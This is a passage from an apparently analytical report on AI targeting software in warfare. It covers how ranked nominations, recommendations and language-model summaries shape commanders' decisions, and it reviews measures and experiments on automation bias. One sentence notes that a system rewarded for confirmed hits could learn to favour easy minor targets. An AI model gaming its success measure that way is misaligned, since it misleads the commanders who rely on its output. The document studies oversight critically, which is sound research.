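Ranking software puts possible targets in order, often by multiplying the estimated chance that an object is what it seems to be by a value for its importance. If the lorry has a 60 per cent chance of being a launcher and staff value a launcher at 10, it scores 6. A command post with a 90 per cent chance and a value of 5 scores 4.5, so the lorry ranks first. If staff had valued a launcher at 7, the lorry would score 4.2 and rank second, with no change in the evidence about it.

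A ranked list shows the order of candidates but not the differences between their scores. Numbers 100 and 101 may have nearly identical scores, but if somebody has fixed the list's length at 100, a reviewer never sees number 101. The list will also contain 100 names even on a day when nobody in the population is a good candidate, so staff who receive 100 names every morning can't infer that there are 100 targets.

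In the invented population, suppose the system passes on only the 100 highest-scoring of its 5,850 flags. If high scores do go with real targets, this list will contain a larger share of them than the flags as a whole. How much larger depends on how the scores are distributed, which can't be worked out from the earlier figures. Suppose 60 of the 100 are lawful targets. The reviewer sees 100 people with high scores, and could find the 40 mistakes by reviewing carefully with good independent evidence.

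The system is right about 60 per cent of the top 100 people on its list. It also flags another 5,750 people, of whom 840 are targets and 4,910 are not, so just under 15 per cent of those flags are right. A reviewer who sees only the top 100 might reasonably conclude that the system is right 60 per cent of the time. If a commander impressed by that list asks for a much longer one, a smaller share of the people on it will be targets, and the first list gives no indication of how much smaller.

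The reviewer also cannot learn how many targets the system missed. In the example, 100 of the 94,150 people without flags are targets, but in a real population nobody would know that number. To estimate it, staff would have to investigate people the system did not flag. A random sample of 500 would contain about half a target on average, so they would need to check many thousands for a usable estimate. Checking flagged people below the cut is more practical, because a random 500 of them would contain about 73 targets, enough to show that the share of targets drops sharply there.

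Without such samples, the problem can grow over time. If developers retrain the system using only reviewers' verdicts on the top 100, the system gets no new data about the kinds of people it already ranks low. Members of an enemy unit who never use phones could stay near the bottom of the list indefinitely, and every review of the top 100 would still look satisfactory.

### Proposed action

Software that proposes an action begins with a target and a set of possible responses. For the lorry, it might list every drone, aircraft and artillery battery within reach, remove those without a suitable weapon, estimate the result of each remaining option and sort them. *Beyond Targeting* gives the example of software that shows an artillery officer the likely threats, the priority for engaging them and the units best placed to do so. Such software can also write and send the orders.

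Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an imagined case that covers the whole sequence. A system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social-media posts, and gives analysts a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius, flags the larger radius, and revises its estimate of civilian harm.

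The system in this story works well. Its officers can see the extra risk and weigh it against the chance that the target escapes. But the analyst's restriction removed the option of waiting for a smaller weapon, and a commander who joined late might not know that option had existed. Software can only choose from the responses people have given it, which may not include continuing to watch.

Ranking the options also requires a measure of which is better. If the software combines speed, the chance of destroying the target and civilian harm into one number, its designers have fixed how many minutes of delay count as much as one expected civilian death. The legal rule of proportionality contains no such rate. Designers can avoid setting one by showing the estimates side by side, but then people have to compare the options themselves, which takes longer.

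Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system could learn to favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm. A badly chosen measure of success, such as one that rewards every confirmed hit, would tend to cause this. Earlier mistakes also carry over into the proposal. If the tracker swapped the identities of two lorries under the bridge, the software may calculate a strike on the wrong one.

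### Summaries and questions

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now perform some of these operations in ordinary prose. An officer can ask one to summarise the day's reports or answer a question about them.

If forty reports mention the road and the officer asks for a 150-word summary, the model has to leave out most of their content. One patrol noted that a school bus uses the bridge at eight each morning, and whether the summary includes this may affect when, or whether, someone attacks. An inspector can at least look up a detector's threshold, but there is no record of why the model left out the bus.

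The order in which a model receives documents can affect what it selects, regardless of their importance. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, with each set presented in all six possible orders. The overviews scored as modestly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable difference. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found a similarly small bias towards the beginning of a single text. This suggests that the order of the forty reports could matter a little, and staff could test for it by shuffling them and comparing the summaries.

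A bigger danger is that a summary can look complete when it isn't. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 disaster reports that language models wrote from social-media posts with 121 reports by professional humanitarian organisations. For one cyclone, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as well as the professional ones. But across three disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures that officials published on the same day. They also gave less information about dates and sources.

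Much of the fault lay with the social-media posts, which contained few of the official figures. A military model that reads intelligence reports would have better material. Still, the result shows why a page with a paragraph under every heading is poor evidence that the model had enough information to write it. Linking each sentence to its source report would help a reader check the page's claims but wouldn't reveal missing information.

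A language model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot, asked which military documents would benefit from summaries, gave a different list when the conversation was repeated on another day.

A user's question can turn a display into a ranked list. A map of the road with forty vehicle symbols in no particular order is a display, even if a detector produced some of the symbols. The officer types, "Which of these should I worry about most?" The model replies with three vehicles, in order, with a sentence about each. The officer now has a ranked list, although nobody set out to build a ranking system. The model supplied the definition of "worry", the weights and the length of the list in its answer, and a slightly different question might have produced three other vehicles.

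The order of the input also matters. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), a paper on product recommendation systems, notes that language models can rank the same items differently when they are listed in a different order. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) adds that giving every position equal exposure on average isn't enough to make the rankings consistent. Neither study involved ranking military targets, but the forty vehicles also reach the model in some order, perhaps the order in which the drone saw them.

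If the officer instead asks, "Which one should we hit first, and with what?", the software replies with a recommendation, using the same map, data and model as before. A legal adviser who inspected the software that morning would have seen a map with a text box beside it, but no recommendation.

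## What it means for a commander's decision to be influenced, and how to measure it

A strike on the lorries needs a commander's approval, whatever the officer types into the text box. That rule gives the commander formal authority. The software's influence is how much its output changes the commander's decision, and this can be large or small under the same approval rule.

### Formal authority and influence

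Economists have studied a similar gap inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate investigates several projects and proposes one. The superior can always overrule the proposal, and she chooses how much effort to spend learning about the projects herself. If she learns enough, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she does best to accept the proposal, because she might pick something worse. If a superior has a hundred cases but time to understand only twenty, she controls the decisions in those twenty, and whoever writes the proposals largely controls the rest.

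The superior in this model is neither lazy nor biased, so a high approval rate need not mean that anyone has behaved badly. The model concerns people whose interests differ, and software has no interests of its own. But its thresholds and weights may reflect its designers' priorities instead of the commander's, which creates much the same problem.

Some definitions of human control require only that a human formally take part in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, defines a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A commander who clicks "approve" on every file within seconds meets that definition, since nothing would happen without the click. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a military can keep a human nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively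 determines the available options.

A program's influence can also improve a decision, as when it correctly identifies a school beside the road and the commander calls off the strike. Detecting automation bias therefore requires measuring the program's accuracy as well as its influence.

### Four routes to a decision

Software can change a judgement the commander has already formed, form the first judgement, determine which cases the commander sees, or affect how much time they have for each.

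Suppose an officer watches the video, decides that a vehicle is a crane lorry, then sees the label "missile launcher" and changes her mind. Psychologists study this situation with judge-advisor experiments, in which a "judge" gives an answer, receives advice and answers again. This kind of influence is the easiest to measure because researchers can compare the two answers.

If the label is on the screen before the officer first looks, she may never form her own view. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, argue that when software gathers and interprets the information, the person becomes mainly a safety check. A later explanation only partly helps, because the person must work backwards from the suggestion. In their experiment on landing a probe on Mars, participants gave their own verdict before they saw the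 computer's. Those who had seen information about conditions there before deciding judged better.

Software also affects which cases people see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no alert. In targeting, a commander could fail to strike a launcher because the software did not flag it, or approve a strike that kills a family because the software did not flag that they were in the building.

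The time available for review can affect a commander's decision even if every label is correct. A targeting team with eight hours a day for reviews can spend 48 minutes on each of ten cases. If new software finds eighty cases a day, the team has six minutes for each, although the approval procedure is the same. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real control to subordinates. The disputed reports of very short reviews in Gaza concern this kind of influence. Software could also have the opposite effect if it saved staff hours of collecting documents and they spent those hours on the difficult cases.

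### Switching rate

The switching rate is the share of cases in which people change their answer after receiving advice. If officers classify 100 vehicles, see a program's labels and change 15 of their answers, the rate is 15 per cent. Kahn and colleagues counted any change of answer when they used this measure with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who identified aircraft, received advice and could then revise their answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a slightly narrower version, which counts only changes that adopt the advice.

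The rate of switching depends on which cases are counted. If the program agreed with the officers' first answers about 70 of the 100 vehicles, only the other 30 gave them a reason to switch. They switched on 15 of those, which is 15 per cent of all the vehicles but 50 per cent of the disagreements. A rate of 15 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in another could therefore describe identical behaviour.

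A switching rate also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice and how often they keep a right answer against incorrect advice. Suppose the program was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements and the officers were right in the other 10. One team switches in 12 of the 20 cases where the program was right and 3 of the 10 where it was wrong, and ends up with nine more correct answers than it started with. Another switches in 5 of the 20 and all of the 10, and ends up with five fewer. Both teams have a switching rate of 15 per cent. Experimenters know the right answers needed to tell the teams apart, but officers in a wartime headquarters often don't.

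### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill 10 civilians. A program estimates 2, and she revises her estimate to 4. Her weight of advice is (4 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10), or 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way toward the program's estimate. She would score 0 if she kept her own estimate and 1 if she adopted the program's.

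Measuring a program's influence on an officer requires knowing what she estimated before she saw its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a study of people who predicted apartment prices with a model's help, explains that a person's final answer can be close to the model's either because they revised it a lot or because they started close. If the program predicts 2 deaths, an officer who expected 4 all along finishes as close to its prediction as one who revised her estimate to 4, but the first officer's weight of advice is 0 because her estimate didn't change.

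That study ignores the signs of the two differences when it divides them, which can hide whether the officer moved toward the advice or away from it. If she distrusts the program and raises her estimate from 10 to 12, the formula above gives −0.25. Without the signs, the result is 0.25, the same as if she had moved down to 8. The measure is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. An officer who starts at 10, is advised 9 and settles on 8 has a weight of 2, although her estimate has moved by only two deaths.

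Equal weights can have different consequences. Suppose the rules send any strike with more than five expected civilian deaths to a higher headquarters. The officer who moves from 10 to 4 can now decide the case herself. Another officer starts at 30, is told 6 and settles on 12. The weight is also 0.75, but his case still goes to headquarters.

Both switching rate and weight of advice require an answer given before the advice, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that people have their own prediction. An officer in a real headquarters may not have formed one. Asking her for one could change her behaviour, because she would have to think about the case first. If she knows advice is coming, she might also put little effort into her first answer. The flat-price study avoided this second problem by collecting all the first estimates before telling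 participants about the model.

### Counterfactual difference

The counterfactual difference is the approval rate for cases when a program nominates them minus the rate for the same cases when it does not. If commanders approve 80 per cent of cases with the nomination and 30 per cent without it, the difference is 50 percentage points. Commanders do not have to give an answer before seeing the nomination, so this measure also works when the nomination forms their first judgement.

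A commander can't decide the same case afresh both with and without an algorithm's output, so researchers compare similar groups of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided on what terms to release people after arrest. Staff calculated risk scores for every case, but gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In the preliminary data, the judge required only a signed promise to return, and no bail money, in 705 of 948 cases with the scores and 705 of 943 without them. The rate was only about 0.4 percentage points lower with the scores.

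However, an average effect near zero can result from opposite effects cancelling out. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the system rated as risky. A targeting program could similarly make commanders more willing to strike vehicles and less willing to strike buildings, with little change in the overall approval rate.

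Researchers can also measure a recommendation's influence without random assignment, by comparing cases on either side of a cut-off. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how the economist Alex Albright did this in Kentucky, where judges already saw each defendant's risk level when a 2011 law recommended no money bail for low and moderate risk. Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, before and after the law. The two groups were nearly alike in risk, but only the first received the recommendation, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that it made judges more lenient. An armed force could similarly compare targets just above and below a nomination threshold, if commanders saw both. The result would apply only to borderline cases, though, and a program may affect obvious ones differently.

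Randomly withholding nominations in a war could mean hiding real threats from a commander, so such a trial is more practical in an exercise. Staff could give some teams files with nominations and others the same files without them. They could also give some teams six minutes per file and others 48, to measure the effect of a faster pace separately. An exercise can't fully reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat, which may change how much people defer to the software.

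### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to measure human responsibility. They define it as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. Responsibility here means causal contribution, not blame.

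Their unit of uncertainty is the bit. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain decision has none. If a commander approves with probability p, the uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy, is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

and the human share is

responsibility = H(decision, given the machine's output) ÷ H(decision)

Suppose a program nominates half of all cases, and commanders approve 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. They approve half of the cases overall, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Knowing whether the program nominated the case reduces this to about 0.29 bits, because the odds are then 95 to 5 for or against approval. The human share is therefore about 0.29. With approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent, it would be 0.72. It would be 1 if commanders approved nominated and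 other cases equally often, and 0 if they approved every nomination and nothing else.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a theoretical weapon whose operator can accept or overrule each of the machine's classifications. They assumed that the operator is rational and shares the designers' priorities. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, even though the operator has the final word on every attack. The share is low because a rational operator relies on the more accurate classifier. A high share is not always desirable either. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which students who were poor at a task would have done better by following an accurate aid.

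A low share doesn't prove influence, because a commander and a program that are both accurate will agree even if she never sees its output. If both classify every vehicle correctly, the output predicts all her decisions and her share is 0. The measure also doesn't distinguish following the program from opposing it. Commanders who approved 5 per cent of nominated cases and 95 per cent of the others would again score 0.29, despite doing nearly the opposite of what the program suggested.

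An inquiry into one mistaken strike can't use this average, because calculating it requires many decisions under stable conditions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, instead compare three sets of probabilities: those a rational person would reach from the machine's information alone, from her own information alone, and from both. If the combined probabilities are a distance of 0.1 from the machine-only set and 0.2 from the human-only set, the human share is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33. If both sources point to the same answer, the share is 0.5. The calculation describes an ideal reasoner, so it can't show what the commander actually thought. A separate score rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew.

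### Two commanders who approve everything

Two commanders could each receive 100 nominations and approve all of them. One might study the original imagery and reports for every case and write down her verdict before she opens the nomination, while the other approves all 100 without looking at any of the files.

| Measure | Commander who studied first | Commander who never looked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 100% | 100% |
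| Switching rate | 0% | No value, because he gave no first answers |
| Weight of advice | No value, because approvals are not numerical estimates | No value, for the same reason |
| Counterfactual difference | 0 points, since she reached her verdicts without the nominations | Unknown until he decides cases without nominations |
| Responsibility measure | No value, because there is no uncertainty to divide | No value, for the same reason |

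Agreement alone can't distinguish the commanders, and the responsibility measure fails because their decisions never vary. Even the counterfactual difference may not distinguish them. If the second commander would have refused all the files had the program not nominated them, his difference is 100 points. But if he approves every file he receives, it is 0, the same as his careful colleague's.

In an exercise, staff could add ten files with serious mistakes, such as a hospital labelled as a command post. The careful commander should refuse most of them, while the other would approve all ten. This tests scrutiny, which is related to influence but distinct from it, since a person can read a file closely and still be persuaded by the program.

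A perfect approval rate is more informative if someone has checked the list independently. If the check finds that 40 of the 100 nominations are not lawful targets, approving them all is strong evidence of a poor review, but it does not prove that the nominations caused the errors. The commander may have studied every case herself and relied on the same faulty intelligence report that the program used.

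### Cases that never reach the commander

The careful commander judges each of the 100 files for herself, but the program influences her decisions by choosing which files she sees. Measuring that influence requires looking at the cases the program left out.

Suppose a program examines 1,000 vehicles and shows a commander 100. She rejects 40 and approves 60, so she seems to exercise a good deal of independent judgement. For the other 900, she has no file to approve and no first answer or estimate to revise. Calculations that use only the 100 files can't detect any effect of leaving out the rest. Douer and Meyer set this problem aside in their weapon example by assuming that the system detects every object.

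Staff could draw 50 of the 900 vehicles at random, prepare files on them and mix them in with the usual files, unmarked. If the commander approves 5 of the 50, she would probably have approved about 90 of the 900, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 190. At 90, the program would have removed more vehicles she would have approved than the 60 she did approve. Her approvals would show that she would have decided differently if she had seen these vehicles, but not that they are lawful targets.

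Even this sample covers only the vehicles in the program's records, so it can't include a launcher the detector missed. To find one, analysts would have to search some of the original footage without the program's help and compare what they find with its list.

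## Experiments comparing displayed information with recommendations

In an experiment, researchers choose what each participant sees, so they can compare people who receive information with people who receive advice. Engineers and psychologists ran such experiments long before the debate over targeting software in Gaza, mainly to design better cockpits and control rooms. They often compared a status display, which describes a situation, with a command display, which recommends a response.

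These comparisons don't exactly match the dispute over targeting. A display that reports ice on an aircraft's tail states a conclusion that software drew from sensor readings, much like a box labelled "missile launcher". This kind of status display corresponds to actionable intelligence, and a command display corresponds to a recommendation. To measure how the software's conclusion affects people, an experiment also needs a group who see only the ordinary instruments.

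### Pilots, aircraft and simulated targets

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, asked 27 pilots to fly 20 simulated landing approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate and whether the pilots were familiar with that kind of icing.

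Both types of aid helped pilots handle the ice when they were accurate, but inaccurate aids of either type could leave pilots performing worse than those who had no aid. The loss was especially large with command displays and unfamiliar icing. Software that mislabels a lorry could likewise leave an officer worse off than with no aid, even if it never proposes a strike. With only nine pilots in each group, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

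Crocoll and Coury reported a similar pattern in 1990, when they compared status information with recommendations in an aircraft-identification task. People did worse after wrong recommendations than after wrong status information.

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had eighteen participants make decisions about engaging targets in a simulated command post, using software that either organised information or advised a decision. Reliable support of either kind made participants faster. When the software was right 80 per cent of the time, wrong advice reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, but when it was right only 60 per cent of the time, both reduced accuracy. Replacing advice with information therefore limited the harm from errors only if the information was fairly reliable.

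### A meta-analysis and its critics

All three experiments suggest that recommendations do more harm than status information when the machine is wrong. Combining many experiments makes it easier to judge whether recommendations also help more when the machine is right. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote. Its main finding, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens performance when it fails.

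In the meta-analysis, an aid counts as more automated if it does more of a given stage of the work, or if it takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings were identical, and −1 means one was the reverse of the other. The average score was 0.51 while the aids were working and −0.34 after they broke down.

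Six of the experiments compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. For these, the average was 0.68 while the aids worked, which suggests that correct recommendations help more than correct information. After a breakdown, the average was −0.90.

That second figure is weaker evidence than it appears that recommendations are a separate danger. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. In one of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants had to keep a simulated process within set values. The researchers also singled out the six studies only after calculating the overall results, and their rankings show which condition did better but not by how much.

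In the breakdown tests, the aid stopped working and people had to do the job by hand, so they knew it had failed. A commander whose software misidentifies a crane lorry as a missile launcher gets no such signal, because the software appears to be working normally. The meta-analysis treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening. Situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased, but the average score was only −0.29 and the individual studies disagreed. The older experiments by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira's team are therefore more direct evidence about wrong advice than the −0.90 figure.

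Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. Jamieson and Skraaning found that performance during failures did not decline as automation increased, and that the operators' measured situation awareness improved.

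Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in the experiment was a plant valve that did not close, not a fault in the computer assistant. A working assistant might well help operators deal with a broken valve, but that reveals little about what they would do if the assistant gave wrong instructions. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference. When asked, the operators did report more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

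These are strong objections to the experiment, but they don't show that the effect occurs among experts in complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that this is unsettled. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory results can predict performance in such work at all, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. If they are right, the results of 18 experiments on simpler tasks may not predict performance in a military headquarters very well.

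### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 army officer cadets invited by their course director completed an experiment run by Kahn and colleagues. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 as part of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers included only people from that study who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

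Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received an answer attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their own. The experimenters described the adviser as either well tested and trained or "still undergoing testing", but the advice was right or wrong at random under every description.

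No group received extra information in place of an answer. In the control rounds, participants got no advice and had no chance to revise. The experiment therefore measures how strongly advice influences people, but can't show whether displayed information would have influenced them less. The advice only identified the aircraft. In a headquarters, that would count as actionable intelligence because it doesn't propose an attack. But identifying the aircraft was the participants' whole task, so for them the advice was a recommended answer.

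The paper contains several rates that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, as the paper's text gives it, with no stated base | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
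| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of switching rates differ by a factor of about two, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. Including the control rounds, where nobody could switch, can't account for the difference, because the cadets' 6.5 per cent is almost exactly the average of their rates with the well-tested adviser and the one still in testing, and both of those involved advice. The 23 and 14 per cent are safer to quote because it is clear what they are percentages of. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

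Only the lower set of figures is broken down by stated confidence. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no clear difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, so cadets who relied more on the "tested" adviser gained nothing. The result shows that they paid attention to what others said about the system. In service, that would help them if the description was based on honest testing, but a vendor's sales claims would mislead them.

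### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because a hidden feature in the harder rounds made the answer impossible to check. Their error rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent seem low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, their adjusted estimates are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. These figures better measure how often a wrong answer from the AI changed a participant's mind.

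The 45 and 44 per cent for "algorithm aversion" are much harder to interpret. If the AI was right in half of the public's 1,592 rounds, it gave right advice about 796 times, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of these as rejections. That would mean people rejected right advice more often (nine times in ten) than wrong advice (about eight times in ten). More likely, the 718 include many rounds in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. The measure is therefore weak evidence for their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

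The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in five practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Guessing would score about 50 per cent because there were only two possible answers. Following advice that is right half the time would therefore not make a person who is guessing less accurate on average, but it would make a cadet who is right three times in four much less accurate. Some of the public's switching may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

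Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so differences in skill may still explain part of the gap. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but accept that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation little direct support, because neither a participant's background in AI nor their trust in it predicted errors after the researchers controlled for group membership.

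The larger public study also suggests that familiarity with AI does not always make people more careful. Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve shows switching in response to AI advice rising with people's AI background until about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 background scale, then falling. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, and the matched public averaged 0.25. If the curve applied to both groups, the cadets should have switched more than the public, but they did not. Some other difference between the groups probably matters, perhaps skill at the task, military training or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

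### Judging first

One widely discussed remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Every participant in the cadet experiment did this, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones, so the remedy doesn't prevent all such errors. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiment can't show how many more mistakes people would have made if they had.

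Software can enforce the order in which an operator makes a decision and sees the system's prediction. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that learns how an operator responds to cases and predicts the operator's decision in a new one. It can show this prediction beforehand, as a recommendation, or after the operator has decided. Such a tool might catch a tired analyst's departures from her usual standard, but it would also learn any habitual mistake, such as taking crane lorries for launchers.

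### Context and explanations

In an experiment on landing a probe on Mars, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether background information helps people judge a computer's advice. Some participants saw the proposed landing path immediately. Others first saw the satellite positions, the weather and the expected angle of entry, and some of this group also had to answer questions about that information. For 90 participants, the computer's advice was always correct. For another 90, it was correct 60 per cent of the time and failed under one condition, which participants had to discover for themselves.

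The background information improved people's final decisions as well as their first ones. It also helped them work out when the computer made mistakes, and made their trust in it better match its accuracy. A targeting officer might get a similar benefit from studying the road, the weather and recent traffic before opening a file on one lorry. But the Mars task had no time limit, and an officer with six minutes for a file might skip that step.

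*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), a follow-up, compared this approach with explanations of the computer's advice. It used data from 180 participants, who received background information, a one-sentence explanation, both or neither. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited measurements that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice, so an attentive reader could notice the error.

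Background information and explanations led to equal agreement on final decisions. But people with background information over-relied on the computer less often and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. Both methods increased mental effort by the same amount. The comparison is imperfect because Srivastava and Feigh took the results for two of the groups, one with background information alone and one with neither aid, from their earlier experiments. It still suggests that an officer may learn more from seeing the situation than from reading why the software reached its answer.

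People can take in only so much of a situation. Marusich (2016), who studied a simulated command post, cites earlier research suggesting that extra information can impair performance if designers ignore its relevance and presentation. Adding twenty map layers to a commander's screen would provide more context but could also make a school harder to see.

### Evidence for and against

Software can also list evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the conclusion to the user. For the lorry, it might list the vehicle's length and a nearby radio signal as evidence for a launcher, and the absence of an escort as evidence against. In the 1990s, the US Navy developed an experimental aid that showed air-defence crews the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat.

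Thao Le and colleagues tested a modern version in 2024, using civilian tasks. People made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against than when given a recommendation, and they followed wrong machine judgements less often. They were also slightly more likely to ignore the machine when it was right. That is a minor drawback in many settings, but an air-defence crew might not accept it if the ignored warning concerned an incoming missile.

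This design removes the recommendation, but it still differs from a plain display because software classifies the radio signal as evidence of a launcher and sets how much weight it carries. If the software has wrongly attributed a farmhouse's radio signal to the lorry, the officer's and the machine's conclusions will both rest on that error. An officer with access to the original report of the signal would have a better chance of noticing the mistake.

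### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and only three experiments used experts. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the results, but three studies are too few to rule out an effect. The cadets are more like the people who will use targeting software, although they had not yet been commissioned. A senior officer may recognise a bad nomination that a cadet would miss, or may check nominations less closely after approving many good ones.

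The cadets' adviser was right about half the time, which is too inaccurate for a real targeting program, so the experiment is probably a poor guide to how often officers would follow a real system's wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A headquarters with a more accurate program could therefore be more likely to follow a wrong answer, while still making fewer mistakes in total.

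Danger could also lead people to reject an algorithm's output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Survey participants don't face that stress, since they have no reason to fear that an aircraft they misidentify will attack them.

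Experimenters can measure error clearly when a task has known right answers, but this also makes the task simpler. An aircraft in the cadet experiment was either friendly or hostile. In a war, staff may disagree about whether a mechanic who repairs an armed group's lorries is a lawful target, and nobody may ever learn how many civilians were in a destroyed building. Software could influence such decisions more, because people have less to check it against, or less, if officers know the answer is uncertain and argue about it.

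Most of these experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas a strike usually involves several people. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may catch each other's errors, or each may assume that somebody else has checked the label. Kahn and colleagues add that a military might instruct staff, through its standard procedures, to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who trusted the program too much for that reason would be following orders, so a test of her personal bias would not reveal the cause. They suggest experiments with whole teams to study this.

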